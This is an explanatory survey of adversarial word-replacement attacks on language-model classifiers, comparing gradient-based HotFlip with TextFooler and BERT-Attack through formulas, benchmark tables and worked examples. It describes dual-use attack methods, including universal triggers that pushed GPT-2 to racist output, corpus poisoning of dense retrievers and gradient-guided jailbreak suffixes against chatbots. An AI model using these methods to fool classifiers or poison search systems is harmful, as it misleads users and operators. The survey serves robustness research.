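# BERT-based word replacement attacks and how they differ from gradient attacks on language models

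## How word replacement attacks work and how they are measured

A word replacement attack changes a few words of a text so that a language model gets it wrong but a human reader still understands it the same way. The altered text is an adversarial example, which is any input changed slightly to make a model err while the correct answer stays the same. The idea comes from image recognition. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) cites the standard illustration, in which a classifier confidently labels a picture of a panda a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in text. A sentiment classifier that used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated the phrase negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced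 "perfect".

The model under attack is called the victim model, and the main attacks on it fall into two families according to how they choose the new words. Gradient attacks, such as HotFlip (2017), need the victim's weights to compute the gradient. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss (a number for how wrong the output is), which measure how the loss would change with a small change in each input number. BERT-Attack and related methods, which appeared from 2020 on, use a second language model to generate the replacements and need only the victim's output scores.

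### The task, and why text makes it hard

Write F for the victim, x for the original text, y for its correct label and x′ for the altered text. The attacker wants the x′ that raises the victim's loss L as far as possible while the change in meaning stays within a limit:

maximise L(F(x′), y) subject to Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here Sim is a measure of similarity and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. In practice most attacks on classifiers stop as soon as the predicted label changes, rather than searching for the maximum. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) requires only that F(x′) ≠ F(x) and that the similarity be at least ε. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also requires the label to change, but maximises the fluency and similarity of the altered text within a fixed budget of queries (a query is one text submitted to the victim for an output).

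To attack an image model, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. Words can't be changed in such small steps. The victim model turns each word into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and an attacker with access to the model's weights can compute which way to move that vector. But the resulting vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker can replace it with the vector of the nearest real word, but when Xu and colleagues tested several attacks that do this, two of them tended to produce incoherent text.

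The other difficulty is that changing a word can change the meaning. A person still sees a panda after faint noise is added to its picture, but adding "not" can reverse a sentence. Without a rule against changing the correct label, an attacker could easily change a sentiment classifier's prediction by replacing "amazing" with "awful", though the new prediction would be correct. Xu and colleagues therefore say a good adversarial example should fool the victim model, resemble the original text, read fluently and keep the original's correct label. They hold that only people can judge whether the label is unchanged.

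Any change to a text is visible, unlike some changes to an image, so someone has to decide which changes to allow. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the choices with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning. Changing "compare" to "compares" breaks only the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" preserves both, but a reader would suspect tampering. Even a faithful synonym can change the correct answer, as when "wherefore" and "why" are swapped and the task is to tell Early Modern English from Modern.

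### The parts of an attack

A 20-word review with 50 possible substitutes for each word has 51²⁰ − 1 altered versions, or about 10³⁴, which is too many to try. An attack is therefore a search, and Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, an open-source library, around the observation that such searches have four parts. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded. A transformation supplies the candidate set, the words an attack may try at a given position. Constraints remove candidates that damage grammar or meaning too much. A search method chooses what to try next.

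The most common search method is greedy. It ranks the words in the text by importance and replaces them one at a time, starting with the most important, without revisiting earlier replacements. A word's importance is how far the victim model's score for the correct class falls when the attacker hides or deletes that word. Half of the 16 attacks in the library's first published list use this greedy search. Beam search instead keeps several partly altered texts at each step, and genetic algorithms evolve a population of them.

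BERT-Attack and TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, have the same goal and the same greedy search, but they get candidate words from different sources and differ in some constraints. HotFlip differs from both in its search and in using the gradient to find candidates. One attack may have a higher success rate than another because of its goal, candidate source, constraints or search. For example, Jin and colleagues reported better results for TextFooler than for an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm, but the genetic algorithm did better when Morris and colleagues gave the two searches identical constraints.

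### What the attacker can see

White-box attacks, such as HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad, have access to the victim model's weights and can compute gradients through it. Black-box attacks have access only to the model's outputs. In the soft-label setting, the model returns a score for every class. TextFooler and BERT-Attack need these scores because they rank words by how much changing each one lowers a score. In the hard-label setting, the model returns only the chosen class.

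Guo and colleagues point out that most commercial interfaces return no scores, which makes the hard-label setting more realistic, though it is also harder to work in. Their attack starts by swapping random words for synonyms until the label flips, then searches for a less altered text that still flips it. Without scores, it estimates a word's importance by counting how often changes at that position have coincided with a flipped label.

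A transfer attack searches for altered text that fools one model and then tries that text on another. *SEP-Attack* (2026) uses a group of stand-in models to prepare several altered versions of each text and counts a success if any version fools the victim model. This rule is more lenient than allowing one attempt per text.

### Two sources of replacement words

Older attacks take candidate replacements from a set of word vectors. Standard training places words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as opposites often do. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly" but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Such a list is of little use for attacking a sentiment classifier, because replacing a word with its opposite can change the sentiment of the sentence.

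Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, repaired the vectors after training. They took 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from existing dictionaries and adjusted the vectors to minimise a sum of three penalties. With distance defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the penalties work as follows:

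- Antonyms incur a cost whenever their distance is below 1, that is, whenever their vectors meet at less than a right angle.
- Synonyms incur a cost for any distance above zero.
- Words that were neighbours in the original vectors incur a cost for drifting apart, which preserves what the training had learned about everything the dictionaries leave out.

The adjustment took under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The list no longer included opposites, but "afford" is a verb, so substituting it for "expensive" would make most sentences ungrammatical.

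The newer source of candidate words is a masked language model, such as BERT, which learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. *LSBert* (2020), a study of replacing difficult words with simpler ones, contrasts BERT with ordinary language models, which predict the next word from only the preceding ones. The attacker replaces a word with a mask, the model returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the attacker takes the most probable entries as candidates.

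In *What BERT is not* (2019), the larger version of BERT ranked these five words highest for the blank in "Most smokers find that quitting is very ___": difficult, easy, effective, dangerous, hard. All five fit the grammar. But if the original word was "difficult", BERT ranked "easy", which reverses the meaning, above "hard", which preserves it. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, found the same problem with RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, and filtered out antonyms using WordNet, a dictionary of relations between words.

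The two sources therefore have opposite weaknesses. A word's list of counter-fitted neighbours is the same in every sentence, while predictions for a masked position depend only on the rest of the sentence and not on the word that was masked.

### TextFooler, the attack to beat

TextFooler takes its candidates from the counter-fitted vectors. Jin and colleagues first delete each word in turn and record the importance score

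I(wᵢ) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without wᵢ)

where F_y is the victim's score for the correct class. If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, they add the rise in the score of the new label. They drop function words such as "the" and "when", and then work down the ranking.

For each word, the attack collects up to 50 nearest neighbours whose cosine similarity to the word is at least about 0.7, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It substitutes each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a sentence into a vector. It discards candidates whose sentence similarity is below a threshold. If any of the remaining candidates change the victim model's prediction, the attack picks the one among them with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers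 the correct class's score most and moves to the next word.

Much of the attack's strength came from the word ranking. On AG News, a collection of news items on four topics, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 80.8%. Removing the sentence check made the attack stronger but the altered texts less similar to the originals.

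TextFooler's weakness was that its neighbour lists ignored context. Each list mixes a word's different senses, so in one example the attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". Within months, BERT-based attacks instead chose substitutes using the surrounding sentence. TextFooler nevertheless stayed in use, and *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla text models, still lists it as a standard baseline alongside the BERT-based attack BAE.

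### The measures

After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the victim still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack achieves its aim, which for classifiers is to change the prediction. The denominators differ because the attack skips texts that the victim already misclassifies. The TextAttack library's introductory page, *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, describes a run on 200 film reviews. The victim misclassified 43 of them before the attack. Of the other 157, the attack succeeded on 128 and failed on 29. The success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%, and the after-attack accuracy is 29/200, or 14.5%.

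One figure converts into the other as long as the original accuracy is known:

success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) report in *BERT-ATTACK* that their attack lowered the AG News classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 10.6%. The drop is 83.6 points, but the success rate on texts the classifier originally got right is about 89% (83.6/94.2). The same calculation gives a success rate of 86.7% for TextFooler.

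The share of words changed roughly measures how much an attack damages the text, and the number of queries measures its efficiency. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) notes that the number of queries grows with the length of the text, because a greedy attack must query the model once per word to rank the words before it replaces any. Jin and colleagues' results for TextFooler against BERT show how much these figures vary between kinds of text. The success rates are calculated from the accuracies using the formula above.

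| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before → after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (MR) | 20 | 86.0% → 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 | 0.65 |
| News items (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% → 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 | 0.57 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% → 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 0.86 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% → 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 | 0.76 |

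The query column counts only calls to the victim model. It excludes the computing time used to run BERT to propose words or USE to check them.

Researchers use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model (often GPT-2), as a proxy for fluency. To compute it, they average the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each successive word, then take the exponential. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among 50 equally likely words. Researchers treat lower values as a sign of more fluent text, but perplexity measures predictability. On one standard collection of sentences, Vladika and colleagues found an average perplexity of 207 with their model's substitutes and 232 with substitutes chosen by people, while the original sentences scored above 250. Masked language models are designed to propose probable words, so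 perplexity is likely to make attacks that use them look more fluent than they are.

The sentence similarity score is the cosine between two sentence embeddings, usually from the *Universal Sentence Encoder* (USE; Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which maps each sentence to 512 numbers. Two vectors pointing the same way have a cosine of 1. On a standard test of sentence pairs, the more accurate version of USE reached a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings. That is good, but a pair can still score high when people would call the sentences different, and the studies that asked people about validity (whether the altered text keeps the original's meaning or label) found many such pairs. Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because Cer and colleagues preferred to convert the cosine into an angle, as 1 − arccos(cosine)/π, which turns a cosine of 0.5 into 0.67. Jin and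 colleagues found the score steadier on texts of more than ten words, and advised against comparing scores for their short sentence pairs with scores for longer texts.

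## HotFlip: replacement words chosen by gradient

TextFooler has to query the victim model for every word and every replacement it considers. An attacker with the model's weights can instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, and many later gradient attacks on text build on it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip to change single characters. In one example, a classifier labelled a story about Soweto's 100th birthday as world news with 57% confidence. When they changed "mood" to "mooP", it labelled the story science and technology with 95% confidence. The attack made this classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the AG News texts they tried. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% on the altered texts. HotFlip had much less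 success with whole words, because readers can usually understand a word despite a typo, but a swapped word can change what a sentence means.

### The swap score

A word-level classifier receives each word as a one-hot vector, a list with one number per vocabulary word, which is 1 for that word and 0 for all others. Replacing word a with word b therefore subtracts 1 from a's number and adds 1 to b's.

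The attacker runs the text through the model once to get the loss L (a forward pass), then works back from the loss to the inputs to get the derivatives (a backward pass). The backward pass gives a derivative for every number in every one-hot vector, including the places of words that don't appear in the text. HotFlip estimates the effect of the swap as the difference between two of these derivatives:

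score(a → b) = ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

Later papers usually write the score with embeddings. The model uses the one-hot vector to pick out the word's embedding e from a table. If g is the gradient of the loss at e, the chain rule makes the derivative for any vocabulary word equal to the dot product of that word's embedding with g. The score for replacing e with e′ is then

score = (e′ − e) · g

HotFlip estimates the loss after a word swap with the first-order Taylor approximation, L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · g, where e and e′ are the embeddings of the original and replacement words and g is the gradient of the loss at e. The approximation assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate measured at e, however far away e′ is. The attacker computes (e′ − e) · g for every vocabulary word at every position and makes the swap with the highest value.

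A 20-word sentence and a 40,000-word vocabulary allow about 800,000 single-word swaps, and testing each one would take a separate forward pass. HotFlip scores them all with one forward pass, one backward pass and a matrix multiplication. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) used the same score to attack translation models in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They noted that the multiplication takes no more computation than the step in which the model scores its output vocabulary.

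Each swap changes the gradient, so an attacker making several swaps has to recompute it after each one. Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search to choose the swaps, scoring each sequence by the sum of its estimated gains. With a beam of 10 texts and at most five swaps, the search takes roughly 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

The formula has hardly changed since. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, swapping tokens (words or pieces of words) in a model's written reasoning so that a second model trained on that reasoning without permission learns less from it.

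### Why the best-scoring word may not be the best word

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, the current word's embedding is e = (1, 0), and the gradient there is g = (−2, 1). Switching to a candidate word at (0, 0) changes the embedding by (−1, 0), so that word's score is (−1)(−2) + (0)(1) = 2. Switching to another candidate at (1, 1) changes it by (0, 1), which gives a score of 1. HotFlip would choose the word at (0, 0).

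Now suppose the real loss at a point (u, v) is

L(u, v) = 1 − 2(u − 1) − 1.5(u − 1)² + v

Its gradient at (1, 0) is exactly (−2, 1), so the scores are correct as far as the gradient goes. But the squared term, which has no effect on the slope at the starting point, matters a good deal by the time the jump is over:

| Candidate | Jump | Score (estimated rise) | Real rise in loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
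| (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

From (1, 0) to (0, 0), the loss rises until u = 1/3 and then starts to fall. The gradient at the starting point doesn't reveal this turn, and the attacker can't stop partway to measure the slope again because the points in between don't correspond to words.

The score also tends to favour words far from e, where the approximation is usually least reliable. If two words lie in the same direction from e and that direction raises the loss, the farther one scores higher because a dot product grows with the length of the vectors. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make language models malfunction, attributes the errors of HotFlip's successors to these distant replacements and searches only nearby tokens.

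Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured the error in attacks on dense retrievers, search systems that find documents by comparing their vectors with the query's vector. They compared the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with the ranking by real effect. The gradient identified the best token only 9% of the time, but came within the top ten 58% of the time. It is therefore much better for shortlisting tokens than for choosing the best one.

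### Re-checking the shortlist, and what it costs

Most later systems use the gradient scores to shortlist replacement words. They then run the model on the text with each shortlisted word substituted in and keep the word that gives the best actual loss. Each check requires a forward pass, which offsets some of the computation saved by using the gradient.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured the trade-off on character swaps in abusive comments. Their variant, HotFlip+, uses the gradient to discard most swaps and then tests many of the rest on the model. It needed an average of 3.2 swaps per comment to change the prediction, against 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of 10 and 13.8 for HotFlip without a beam. Going by their timings, an attack took about 6.5 seconds with HotFlip+, 2.3 with the beam of 10 and 1 without a beam. Much of the difference in swaps came from a minority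 of comments that were mostly repeated swearing. On the other 85%, HotFlip+ needed 1.7 swaps and HotFlip without a beam needed 2.2, a small gain for more than six times the computing time.

HotFlip needs more computation when the attacker writes a whole passage. Su and colleagues built 30-token passages meant to appear in the results for many unrelated queries. They checked 150 candidates at each of 2,000 steps, or 300,000 per passage, and describe these checks as the main computational burden. At each step, they checked the top five candidates at each of the 30 positions. The usual HotFlip procedure for this task picks one position at random and checks its top 150 candidates, so it can return to a position where no replacement helped. They reported success rates 15% and 17% higher with their method on two collections of queries against the ANCE retriever.

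Computing gradients can take longer than checking candidates. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, found that an earlier implementation took four hours on a GPU to produce one 50-token passage, with most of that time spent computing gradients separately for each query. They replaced each batch of queries with its average vector and cut the time to 15 minutes, with similar results overall. Both versions allowed up to 5,000 steps, with 100 candidates per step. The passages worked poorly on retrievers other than the one whose gradients were used to create them.

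### Keeping the meaning

More accurate estimates don't make the swaps more faithful to the original, because the score measures only the effect on the loss, not grammar or meaning. When Michel and colleagues allowed any word in the vocabulary as a replacement, the attack turned the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into one beginning with "construisant" ("building").

They then limited each word's replacements to its ten nearest neighbours in the translation model's own embeddings. Neighbours are more likely to have related meanings, and the linear estimate is more reliable over shorter jumps. They measured similarity with chrF, which scores two texts from 0 to 100 by the short character sequences they share. For one French-to-English model and three swaps per sentence, the limit raised the similarity between original and altered French from 74.3 to 77.6. It also weakened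 the attack, so the translations lost 15% of their score instead of 26%. Even with the limit, one swap changed "pourquoi" ("why") to "interrogez" ("interrogate").

Ebrahimi and colleagues set stricter rules for their own word swaps. The two words had to be the same part of speech and have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They ruled out replacing stop words (common words such as "the") and swapping one form of a word for another, such as a singular for its plural. They tested the attack on a sentiment classifier for sentences from film reviews and found only 41 adversarial examples, equal to 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had originally got right. Each example needed one or two swaps.

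Some of the 41 examples are convincing. One changes "pleasing" to "satisfying" in "An intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", which keeps much the same meaning. A less convincing one changes "exudes" to "infuses" in a sentence about an actor's charm. The swap satisfies every rule, but the sentence sounds wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples were too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models.

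The 2% figure is only weak evidence against choosing words by gradient. TextFooler succeeded on about 87% of similar film review sentences, but it had looser rules and attacked a different classifier, so comparing the two rates can't show how much of the gap is due to the gradient.

Xu and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they ran both attacks on the same classifiers. Their version of HotFlip made the swap with the largest estimated rise in loss. On film review sentences, a single HotFlip swap cut accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%, while a single TextFooler swap cut it to 49.9%. On restaurant reviews of up to 50 words, one swap lowered accuracy by 4 points with HotFlip and 10 with TextFooler. On a set with restaurant reviews of up to 200 words, the drops were 7 points with HotFlip and 4 with TextFooler. HotFlip was consistently faster, and the gap widened with text length. On the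 set with longer reviews, it took 0.6 seconds per text, while TextFooler took 8.

Without strict rules on its replacements, HotFlip caused a large drop in accuracy on film reviews, but Xu and colleagues warned that all the attacks they tested succeeded partly by changing the text's actual sentiment. Two later gradient attacks, GBDA and TextGrad, partly address this problem by including fluency in the search.

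### Universal triggers

An attacker can add new words instead of editing the original ones. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short sequences, which they called universal triggers, that cause the same error when placed in front of almost any text. The search requires the model's weights, but anyone can use the finished trigger without them.

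The search starts with a dummy trigger, such as "the the the", placed in front of a batch of texts. It averages the gradient over the batch, uses HotFlip's score to shortlist replacements for each trigger word, and keeps those that give the best actual loss on the batch. It then repeats this with new batches. The aim is now to make the model give a particular wrong answer, so the search lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

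For sentiment analysis, Wallace and colleagues barred words that express an opinion, so that the search couldn't just add "awful" to a good review. The search still found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger.

Single words did even more damage in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, putting "nobody" in front of it cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03%. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 0.5% on another model, whose gradients the search had never used. Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data, in which "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions. Choosing words by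 such associations instead of by gradient worked almost as well, with "no" reducing one model's accuracy to 2.3%. The shared training data probably also explains why these triggers transferred so well between models, when the passages made for retrievers did not. These may not all be adversarial examples, since "nobody" at the start of a sentence can change what it claims.

The triggers also worked on models that answer questions about a paragraph. Each trigger included an answer chosen in advance, and the model under attack gave exactly that answer to 32% of "why" questions and to 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. The paper's headline figure of 72% for "why" questions comes from a different model, which Wallace and colleagues had used to select the best shortened version of the trigger. They also searched for a trigger that would make GPT-2, a model that continues a text,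 produce racist output. Of 100 continuations they read, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The same trigger had a similar effect on a version of GPT-2 three times the size.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradient search with a search that samples words at random and keeps those with the best real loss. On positive film reviews, the gradient search cut the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 8.6%, and the random search cut it to 11.3%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 89% to 9.3% with the gradient search and 20.3% with the random search. The gradient helped in both cases, but checking real losses accounted for most of the drop on positive reviews. Moving a short way along the gradient and taking the nearest real word did much worse, leaving accuracy at 68% on positive reviews and 39% on negative ones.

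These searches could use opinion words, which makes the task easier. The gradient search's trigger for positive reviews was "sucks lifeless lifeless", and a person who read that before a favourable review might well be unsure of the review's sentiment. Arockiaraj and colleagues also required certain part-of-speech patterns and penalised improbable phrases. The resulting triggers read better and cut accuracy on positive reviews to about 4%, but one of them was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", so the correct label is still in doubt. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had earlier produced triggers that looked natural to human readers.

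Greedy Coordinate Gradient (Zou et al., 2023) extends the same idea to chatbots. It optimises text added to a request to make the model more likely to give a particular kind of response, and it tests large batches of candidates to compensate for errors in the gradient estimate. It isn't designed to preserve the meaning of an existing text, and the text it adds is usually unreadable. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) class both methods as gradient-guided token attacks, and use HotFlip against models that rank search results or score chatbots' answers.

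## BERT-Attack: replacement words proposed by BERT

Unlike HotFlip, BERT-Attack works without the victim's weights. It ranks words by the victim's output scores and takes the replacements from a separate copy of BERT. Li and colleagues presented it at the language processing conference EMNLP in November 2020. Most of their victims were also versions of BERT, further trained to classify reviews or news items.

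### The algorithm

The attack starts by ranking the words. It replaces each word in turn with BERT's mask symbol, submits the result to the victim and records an importance score:

I(wᵢ) = o_y(S) − o_y(S with wᵢ masked)

S is the original text, and o_y is the victim's logit for the correct class, the raw score that the victim converts into a probability. TextFooler scores words in much the same way, but deletes each word instead of masking it. BERT-Attack then considers only the top-ranked share of the words. A BERT-Attack author told the developers of TextAttack that this share was 40% for most datasets and made little difference, since most attacks need only a few changes.

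Next, the attacker runs the whole sentence through BERT once, with no word masked. For each position, the attacker keeps BERT's K most probable entries as candidates. Li and colleagues set K to 48. The attack then works down the ranking and does the following for each word:

1. It removes stop words from the candidates. For sentiment tasks it also removes antonyms of the original word.
2. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and queries the victim.
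3. If a candidate changes the predicted label, the attack stops there and has succeeded.
4. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's logit most and moves to the next word.

BERT runs only once, on the original sentence, so its suggestions for each word don't reflect any earlier replacements. By the time the attack reaches the fifth word, for example, it may already have replaced four others.

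Unlike TextFooler, BERT-Attack's search does not check candidates for part of speech or sentence similarity. Li and colleagues argue that BERT's predictions already suit the context, so these checks would mostly slow the attack. Later evidence supports leaving out the part-of-speech check. In *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) switched such rules on and off while keeping the search fixed. On AG News, requiring the same part of speech lowered the perplexity of the altered texts, but it also lowered the success rate and increased grammatical errors.

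### Why the replaced word stays visible

Li and colleagues leave the word to be replaced in the sentence, although BERT was trained to fill in masked words. They do this partly to preserve the meaning. If an attacker masks "cat" in "I like the cat", nothing in the input shows that the sentence was about a cat, and "dog" fits just as well. Leaving the word in place also saves computation, because one run of BERT on the intact sentence gives candidates for every word the attack wants to replace, whereas masking would require a separate run for each. BAE, another BERT-based attack from 2020, does mask the word.

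For the point about meaning, Li and colleagues cite *BERT-based Lexical Substitution* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2019), which aimed to find good substitutes, not to fool a model. One test sentence describes a wine as "too strong to drink". BERT suggested "hot", "thick", "sweet" and "much" when "strong" was masked, and "stronger", "strongly", "hard" and "much" when it was visible. The second set is closer to the original, but "stronger" and "strongly" are forms of the same word and don't fit the grammar.

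If the original word is left visible, BERT assigns it about 99.99% of the probability. The candidates are then the highest-ranked words in the remaining 0.01%, and Zhou and colleagues considered that ranking unreliable. As a compromise, they partly hid the word by setting a random 30% of the numbers in its embedding to zero. In the wine example, BERT then suggested "tough", "powerful", "potent" and "hard".

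They also counted how often BERT's top 50 suggestions included at least one substitute that people had proposed for the same sentence. Zhou and colleagues report these results for two standard collections:

| Treatment of the original word | 2007 collection | 2014 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | 79.5% | 81.3% |
| Visible | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Partly hidden | 94.2% | 96.1% |

BERT's best suggestion was much less dependable. On the 2007 collection, it matched a human answer only 9.2% of the time with the word visible and 5.7% with it masked. In *Always Keep your Target in Mind*, Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2022) got 38% on the same collection with the word visible, after reducing all suggestions to their dictionary forms and discarding the original word. They agree that leaving the word visible gives clearly better substitutes than masking it but makes the ranking of the other words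 less reliable.

BERT-Attack takes 48 candidates, so its list will usually contain a good substitute. But the attack chooses the word that harms the victim model most, which may not be the best substitute on the list.

### A worked example

In this example, the victim model correctly rates the review "A charming film with a clever plot" as positive. The scores and candidate lists are invented. The positive logit starts at 4.0 and, for simplicity, the negative logit stays at 1.0, so the prediction flips once the positive logit falls below 1.0.

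Masking each word in turn gives the ranking:

| Masked word | Positive logit | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| clever | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| plot | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| film | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| A | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| with | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| a | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The attacker runs the sentence through BERT with K = 5 and gets "charming", "lovely", "quaint", "boring" and "the" as candidates for the position of "charming". The attack skips the original word and drops "the" as a stop word and "boring" as an antonym. It then tries the other two: "lovely" lowers the positive logit to 3.6, and "quaint" lowers it to 2.1. Neither flips the label, so the attack keeps "quaint" because it lowers the logit more.

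For "clever", the list is "clever", "smart", "complicated", "stupid" and "very". After filtering, "smart" and "complicated" remain. "Smart" lowers the logit from 2.1 to 1.7, and "complicated" lowers it to 0.6. The victim now classifies "A quaint film with a complicated plot" as negative, and the attack stops after 12 queries: one for the original text, seven for the ranking and four for the candidates.

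Both new words fit the grammar and pass the antonym filter, which catches only outright opposites. But "lovely" and "smart" were closer in meaning to the original words, and the attack rejected them because they did less damage. A competent sentiment classifier reacts most to a replacement that is less favourable, so a search for the most damaging word will tend to pick the less faithful words on the list.

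### Words that BERT splits into pieces

BERT's vocabulary has only about 30,000 entries. Common words have their own entry, but BERT divides rarer ones into pieces, so "overacted" might become "over", "act" and "ed". BERT then predicts a piece for each position, and the attack has to combine these predictions to replace the whole word. With K candidates for each of t pieces, there are K^t combinations. If K is 48, two pieces give 2,304 combinations, three give 110,592 and four give about 5.3 million.

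The attack turns the combinations back into words, uses BERT to compute the perplexity of each, and keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity. These steps don't add to the query count because they run on the attacker's own copy of BERT.

Li and colleagues also ran the attack without its method for handling split words, so that it skipped any word BERT had broken into pieces. After-attack accuracy rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp business reviews and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, so handling the pieces makes the attack modestly stronger. It also lengthened the average attack on an IMDB film review from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds, which seems too small an increase if the code really scored every combination of replacement pieces.

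The version in OpenAttack, another open-source library of attacks, keeps four predictions per piece and scores only the first 24 combinations. A three-piece word then has 64 combinations. Because the code lists them in order, the first 24 include only the top two predictions for the opening piece. The code also scores each combination without the surrounding sentence, so the choice of replacement for these words no longer depends much on context. TextAttack's version comes with a warning that the attack is "super slow" and a recommendation to use fewer candidates. The growth of K^t is a likely cause of the slowness.

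### Results against TextFooler and the genetic attack

Li and colleagues compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler and with the genetic attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. They attacked a BERT classifier trained for each task. They used the same 1,000 test texts per task as the TextFooler study, but ran the genetic attack on only 50 of the fake news articles and 50 of the IMDB reviews because it was so slow.

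| Texts (accuracy before attack) | Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake news (97.8%) | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 | 0.81 |
| | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 | 0.76 |
| | Genetic | 58.3% | 1.1% | 28,508 | – |
| Yelp reviews (95.6%) | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 | 0.77 |
| | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 | 0.74 |
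| | Genetic | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 | – |
| IMDB reviews (90.9%) | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 0.86 |
| | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | – |
| AG News (94.2%) | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 | 0.63 |
| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 0.57 |
| | Genetic | 51.0% | 16.9% | 3,495 | – |

BERT-Attack fools the classifier only slightly more often than TextFooler does. Converted into success rates, its lead is about 1.5 to 4 percentage points. The attacks differ more in how many words they replace. In a news article of 885 words, BERT-Attack replaces about 10 words and TextFooler about 104. In a Yelp review of 157 words, they replace about 6 and 20. BERT-Attack also needs 40% to 65% fewer queries.

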